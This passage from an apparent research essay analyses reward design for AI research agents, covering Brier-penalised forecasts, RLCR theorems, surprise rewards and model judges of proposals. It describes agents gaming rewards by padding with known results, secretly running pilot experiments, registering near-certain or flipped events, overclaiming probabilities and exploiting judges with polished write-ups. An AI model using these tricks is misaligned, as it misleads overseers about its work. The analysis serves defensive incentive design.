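But the simulations don't show that a laboratory should run random experiments. In the simulated world, every observation takes the same resources, and the final test covers every region equally. A random choice among all possible machine-learning experiments would mostly produce ones whose results depend on chance, such as comparisons between random seeds. Dubova and colleagues acknowledge that their test didn't reward specialising, that perfectly random choice may be impossible, and that choosing data selectively can speed up learning when the scientist's assumptions are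 right. They don't tell individual scientists to avoid experiments guided by theory.

The result applies more directly to an assigned set. If someone has already gathered a pool of experiments worth forecasting, choosing from it at random keeps both the agent and the question writer from drifting towards experiments the agent already explains well. But someone still has to decide which experiments belong in the pool.

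## Paying separately for the worth of the experiment

A laboratory that can tell which experiments belong in such a pool can use the same judgement to reward the agent's own proposals. Someone other than the agent gives each experiment a worth V before it runs, and the agent receives

reward = V − k × (q − outcome)²,

where k sets how much a bad forecast costs. The agent's forecast doesn't affect V, so honesty is still the best policy, and an honest agent expects V − k·p(1 − p).

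| Experiment | Belief p | Worth V | Expected reward, k = 1 | Expected reward, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known result | 0.99 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | −1.25 |
| Informed question | 0.8 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Secret pilot | 0.99 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Open question | 0.6 | 1 | 0.76 | −0.20 |

With k = 1, both worthwhile experiments score far higher than the other three. In the simplified model of training, 100 updates raise the chance of choosing one of them from 40% to more than 99.9%. With k = 5, the open question scores lower than the known result, and its chance of being chosen drops from 20% to under 2%. An agent allowed to propose nothing and score zero would also prefer that to the open question.

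The safe range for k depends on the size of the forecasting loss. An experiment with a certain result has no expected loss, so another experiment beats it whenever its extra worth exceeds k·p(1 − p), which is at most k/4. If V is always 0 or 1, any k below 4 therefore ranks every worthwhile experiment above every worthless one. If V can take values in between, k must be smaller. With k = 1, an experiment worth 0.2 whose result is a toss-up earns −0.05, less than the 0 earned by a worthless experiment with a known result.

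Padding stops paying too. Forty known results added 39.6 to the agent's total under the plain accuracy reward, and here they subtract 0.4.

However, the agent can still use two of the older tricks on worthwhile experiments. With k = 1, it can raise its reward for the open question from 0.76 to about 0.99 by secretly running the experiment first, or by registering an event that is almost sure to happen, such as "at least −3 points". To prevent the second trick, the judge would have to rate the registered event along with the experiment, or an outsider would have to write the event.

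### The theorem behind correctness plus a Brier term

The combined reward resembles RLCR, which rewards a language model for correct answers and subtracts the Brier loss on its stated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any given answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. It also proves that, among answers with honestly stated confidence, the one most likely to be right has the highest expected reward.

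The proof is short. If the model answers correctly with probability p and says so, it expects p from the correctness point and loses p(1 − p) on the Brier term:

p − p(1 − p) = p².

This rises with p all the way from 0 to 1, so the model never gains by choosing a worse answer.

Doubling the Brier term removes the guarantee. The expected reward becomes p(2p − 1), so giving up scores higher on average than an honest attempt whenever p is below 0.5. With a general weight k, the threshold is 1 − 1/k, which is 0.8 for k = 5.

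Damani and colleagues also give a condition for other scoring rules. Suppose a correct answer earns λ points and S is the loss on the stated confidence. Better answers always pay at least as well if

S(p, right) − S(p, wrong) ≤ λ for every p.

The left side is how much more an honest forecaster loses when its answer is right than when it is wrong. For the Brier loss this is 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so one point for correctness is just enough. For the logarithmic loss it grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no fixed number of points is enough.

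They tested this with a small game. A model saw up to five draws from a lottery with five possible results, and could either predict the next draw or give an invalid answer with a confidence of 0. After training with the logarithmic loss, it gave the invalid answer almost every time and was never right. With the Brier loss, it kept predicting and was right 34.4% of the time. But on HotpotQA, the logarithmic version answered 59.5% of questions correctly, so a flawed reward doesn't always produce the behaviour it encourages.

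Tan and colleagues, whose own training runs showed models giving up under the doubled penalty, extend the theory to rewards in which the payment for a correct answer may depend on the confidence. Write f(c) for the reward when the model is right with stated confidence c, and g(c) for the reward when it is wrong. The scheme is safe exactly when

f′(c) ÷ (c − 1) = g′(c) ÷ c ≤ 0 for every c, and f(0) ≥ g(0),

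where f′ and g′ are the slopes of f and g. (At zero, f and g stand for the values they approach as confidence falls.) The equality makes honest confidence optimal. The sign ensures that higher confidence never reduces the reward for a right answer or increases it for a wrong one. The last condition requires a right answer to pay at least as much as a wrong one even when the model has no confidence in it. Checking this at zero is enough, because the slope of the honest model's expected reward is f(c) − g(c), which can only grow as c rises. For a Brier term with weight k, f(0) is 1 − k and g(0) is 0, so k can be at most 1.

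The extra freedom can make a logarithmic penalty safe. One of the safe schemes gives a reward of c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. A right answer given with low confidence therefore gets almost no reward, but a wrong one doesn't get more.

They also link these schemes to a quiz proposed by Kalai and colleagues. A right answer scores 1, declining to answer scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), so a sensible player answers only when its confidence exceeds t. Averaging over many values of t gives a safe reward. RLCR is the case where t has density 2(1 − t), which makes low thresholds more common than high ones.

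A research laboratory can choose k more freely than these theorems suggest. The limit is 1 for question answering because the correctness point depends on the same uncertain event as the forecast, whereas the agent is certain to receive a V fixed in advance. Keeping k below 1 still has an advantage, because a worthwhile experiment then earns more than a worthless one in every run, even after the worst possible forecast. With k between 1 and 4, an honest agent is guaranteed this only on average. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) points out a similar problem in RLCR, where the lowest reward for a correct answer equals the highest reward for a wrong one, both 0, and tries a weight of 1/3 to separate them.

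### Why success cannot stand in for worth

RLCR needs an answer key, and a designer without one might treat "the registered event occurred" as the correct answer. The expected reward would again be p², but the consequences would be very different.

| Experiment | Belief p | Expected reward p² | Worth V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known result | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Informed question | 0.8 | 0.64 | 1 |
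| Secret pilot | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Open question | 0.6 | 0.36 | 1 |

The experiment with a known result now scores 0.62 higher than the open question, compared with 0.23 higher under the plain accuracy reward. In the simplified model of training, the chance of choosing a worthwhile experiment falls from 40% to under 2% after 100 updates, compared with 13% under the plain accuracy reward.

The theorem still holds here, but the incentive it describes is the wrong one. A model answering someone else's question can raise p only by finding a better answer, whereas a research agent that chooses its own experiment can raise p by choosing an easier one. The agent can also keep the same experiment and turn a sure failure into a sure success by registering the opposite event, "accuracy does not rise by 1 point".

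Success is a fairer measure when someone has already set the goal, as in the tasks Foster and colleagues used, where a bigger improvement is better. But for V to reward research in general, it must either be the same whatever the result or depend on how much we learn from it.

### Surprise as a measure of worth

In a simple enough setting, a program can calculate how much information an experiment should yield. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) trains a model to play Twenty Questions with a two-part reward. Each question earns its expected information gain, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a second reward depends on whether and how quickly the model identifies the hidden object. The paper treats asking good questions and knowing when to answer as distinct skills, so it rewards them separately. Calculating the expected information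 gain this way requires a list of possible answers, which research does not have.

AutoDiscovery instead rewards experiments whose results shift a language model's answers. Agarwal and colleagues collect 30 true-or-false answers from GPT-4o before giving it the results and 30 afterwards. If k₁ of the first 30 answers are "true", they give a Beta distribution, a standard description of uncertainty about a probability, with parameters 1 + k₁ and 31 − k₁. The system then adds the second 30 answers, k₂ of them "true", which changes the parameters to 1 + k₁ + k₂ and 61 − k₁ − k₂. It measures surprise as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. The surprise counts only if the distribution's mean crosses 50%, in which case the search receives a reward of 1.

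Suppose 24 of the first 30 answers are "true" and only 3 of the second 30 are. The average belief falls from 0.78 to 0.45, which counts as a surprise. But if all 30 first answers are "true" and only 1 of the second 30 is, the average is still 0.52, and the search gets no reward. Pooling the answers makes the model's firmest beliefs the hardest to overturn, although overturning one would probably be the most valuable result.

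The reward steers a tree search rather than training the model. The search spends more of its budget on lines of enquiry that have already produced surprises. With 500 hypotheses for each of 21 datasets, it found 5–29% more surprises than the alternatives. Agarwal and colleagues then compared the surprise reward with three simpler ones, based on asking the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful. People with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical subject rated 1,620 of the resulting hypotheses.

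| Reward used in the search | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the model's belief | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model asked if surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model asked if interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model asked if useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The belief-change reward was far better at finding results that surprised people, but people found those results no more interesting or useful than the others. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too subjective to measure well. The ratings are equally consistent with surprise and usefulness being different things. On this evidence, a laboratory that wants V to mean usefulness has little reason to use surprise instead.

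Later work found further gaps between the two. *StatefulDiscovery* (2026) found that most of AutoDiscovery's surprises on a hurricane dataset came from evidence against the hypothesis. A system can therefore score well by proposing plausible claims that turn out to be false, without improving anyone's understanding of hurricanes. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) found that some surprises were not new, because the original system compares every hypothesis with the model's starting beliefs, even after hundreds of experiments. Human experts judged that 29.54% of the supposedly surprising hypotheses in neuroscience, and 25% in social science, followed from earlier discoveries in the same search. The paper proposes updating the model's beliefs as the evidence comes in.

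Rewarding surprise also conflicts with rewarding accurate prediction. If the laboratory measured surprise by the agent's own Brier loss and rewarded it at the same rate as it penalized bad forecasts, the reward and penalty would cancel. If it rewarded surprise at a higher rate, the agent would gain from being wrong. An agent that believed an event had an 80% chance would then maximize its expected reward by forecasting 0%.

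The conflict disappears if the agent is rewarded for an outsider's surprise instead of its own. The outsider's Brier loss minus the agent's is the difference reward, which has an expected value of (p − r)². If the laboratory doubles the weight on the outsider's loss, the agent's expected reward becomes 2(p − r)² + p(1 − p). The coin toss then earns 0.25 and the open question 0.24, so the noise-seeking problem returns.

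### Models and people as judges of proposals

The more direct approach is to ask a judge which experiments are worth running. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark from Anthropic, tests whether models can do this for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Each researcher worked alone, then discussed disagreements with a partner and revised the scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher strongly preferred one to the other.

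Other researchers' scores agreed with those preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Most of the others, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. With only 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points. More thinking helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting.

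The overall accuracy figure understates the problem for training. GRPO would reward an agent by comparing several attempts at the same prompt, which is the kind of comparison that models handled worst. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 same-prompt pairs right. Baig and colleagues found that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answered its prompt, although they were instructed not to. Hiding the prompt raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

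People would not be an easy replacement. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with colleagues they had not talked to only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement reached 68%, but only on the 65 of 353 comparisons where the researchers said they were strongly confident. A benchmark can leave out the doubtful cases, but training requires a value for every rewarded experiment. The process also took four researchers about ten minutes each per proposal.

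Citations supply many more judgements. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, one with significantly more citations than the other. They trained models to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. A pair counted as correct only if the model chose the more cited paper in both orders. Their 30-billion-parameter model was correct on 82.7% of test pairs, up from 69.7% before training and slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. The model did equally well on papers published after its training data ended.

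They then used the judge to train a second model. The model read a paper and proposed several follow-up ideas, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. After training, the model's ideas looked more promising than they had before.

Predicting citations falls short of judging worth. In one published example, the judge preferred a paper on an optimisation algorithm to one on data synthesis partly because algorithms stay relevant for longer, which is a judgement about the topic more than the study. Abstracts also usually report results, which a proposal doesn't have yet. *TastyBench*, an early project, found models quite bad at predicting how quickly papers gather citations, and its creators suspect that citations are a flawed measure of research taste anyway.

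A laboratory could instead check whether other researchers later pursue the same idea. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared over 90,000 of their proposals with papers from 2026. In blinded reviews, experts rated the models' proposals below the human papers, with the largest gap on expected success. The proposals that resembled no human paper were rated lowest. This suggests that resemblance to later papers is some evidence of a proposal's quality. But a reward based on it would arrive a year late and would favour ideas that many people were going to have anyway.

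### What an unreliable judge does to the reward

Suppose the judge has a fixed probability of rating an experiment's worth correctly and otherwise gives it the opposite value. A judge that is right 60% of the time gives worthwhile experiments an average V of 0.6 and worthless ones 0.4. Given one of each, it would pick the worthwhile one 60% of the time if it broke ties at random, so its accuracy is roughly comparable with the figures from *TASTE*. The table uses k = 1.

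| Experiment | True worth | Judge right 60% of the time | Judge right 77% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known result | 0 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Coin toss | 0 | 0.15 | −0.02 |
| Informed question | 1 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Secret pilot | 0 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Open question | 1 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

With the weaker judge, the known result again scores higher than the open question. The average gap in V has shrunk from 1 to 0.2, so k must be below 0.8 to guarantee the right order. The limit is 4 for a perfect judge and about 2.2 for one that is right 77% of the time.

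This calculation is optimistic because it assumes the judge's errors are random. Random errors average out over many proposals, but an agent in training will find the proposals the judge consistently overrates. *TIGER* (2026), which trains a model on one researcher's preferences, lists what such an agent might learn to produce: polished descriptions, repackaged literature and unsupported claims to have completed experiments. A known result with an impressive write-up could then earn the full worth of 1 while incurring only a tiny forecasting loss, and a smaller k would not prevent this.

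### Whether a good judge makes forecasts unnecessary

One can object that the forecast reward adds little once a reliable judge of worth exists. With k = 0, the agent earns 1 for each worthwhile experiment and 0 for each worthless one, which is the ideal ranking. Any positive k makes the ranking slightly worse because it favours the informed question over the open one. If the judge is unreliable, the forecast reward brings back the bias towards obvious experiments. So the forecast reward never improves the choice of experiments on the example menu.

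Rewarding forecast accuracy as well can help keep the agent's claims honest. Damani and colleagues compared RLCR with training on correctness alone, which is the question-answering equivalent of setting k to zero. On HotpotQA, accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% with the Brier term and 63.0% without it. But the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03 with the term and 0.37 without it, because the model trained only on correctness gave high confidence to nearly every answer. On six other datasets, the gap was 0.21 with the term and 0.46 without it. A research agent rewarded only for worth would have just as little reason to state its chances carefully, and a laboratory needs to know those chances when deciding what to fund.

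Overclaiming is a bigger danger if the judge believes what the agent tells it. Suppose the judge sets V to B times the agent's stated probability of a breakthrough. The agent's best forecast is then

q = p + B ÷ (2k),

up to a maximum of 1. If B is 0.5 and the agent believes the chance is 10%, it will claim 35% when k = 1 and 18% when k = 3. With no forecast term it would claim certainty. The penalty therefore limits exaggeration without removing it, and a k large enough to make it negligible would revive the preference for obvious experiments. Hiding the forecast from the judge removes this incentive, but the proposal's text can still exaggerate. The Brier loss restrains only claims that the agent has registered as events, so the judge should ignore promised results that the agent hasn't registered.

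The laboratory can also keep the forecast term from influencing the choice of experiment at all. Damani and colleagues took a model trained to answer correctly and trained it further on the Brier loss alone. When the loss applied to everything the model wrote, its accuracy fell to zero. When the loss applied only to the model's assessment of its confidence, accuracy stayed at 62.0%, although the confidence was less well calibrated than with RLCR. A research agent could likewise earn only V for its proposal and only the Brier reward for its forecast, so k would no longer affect which experiments it proposed. Any pilot runs would have to count as part of the proposal, because rewarding them for a better forecast would teach the agent to peek.
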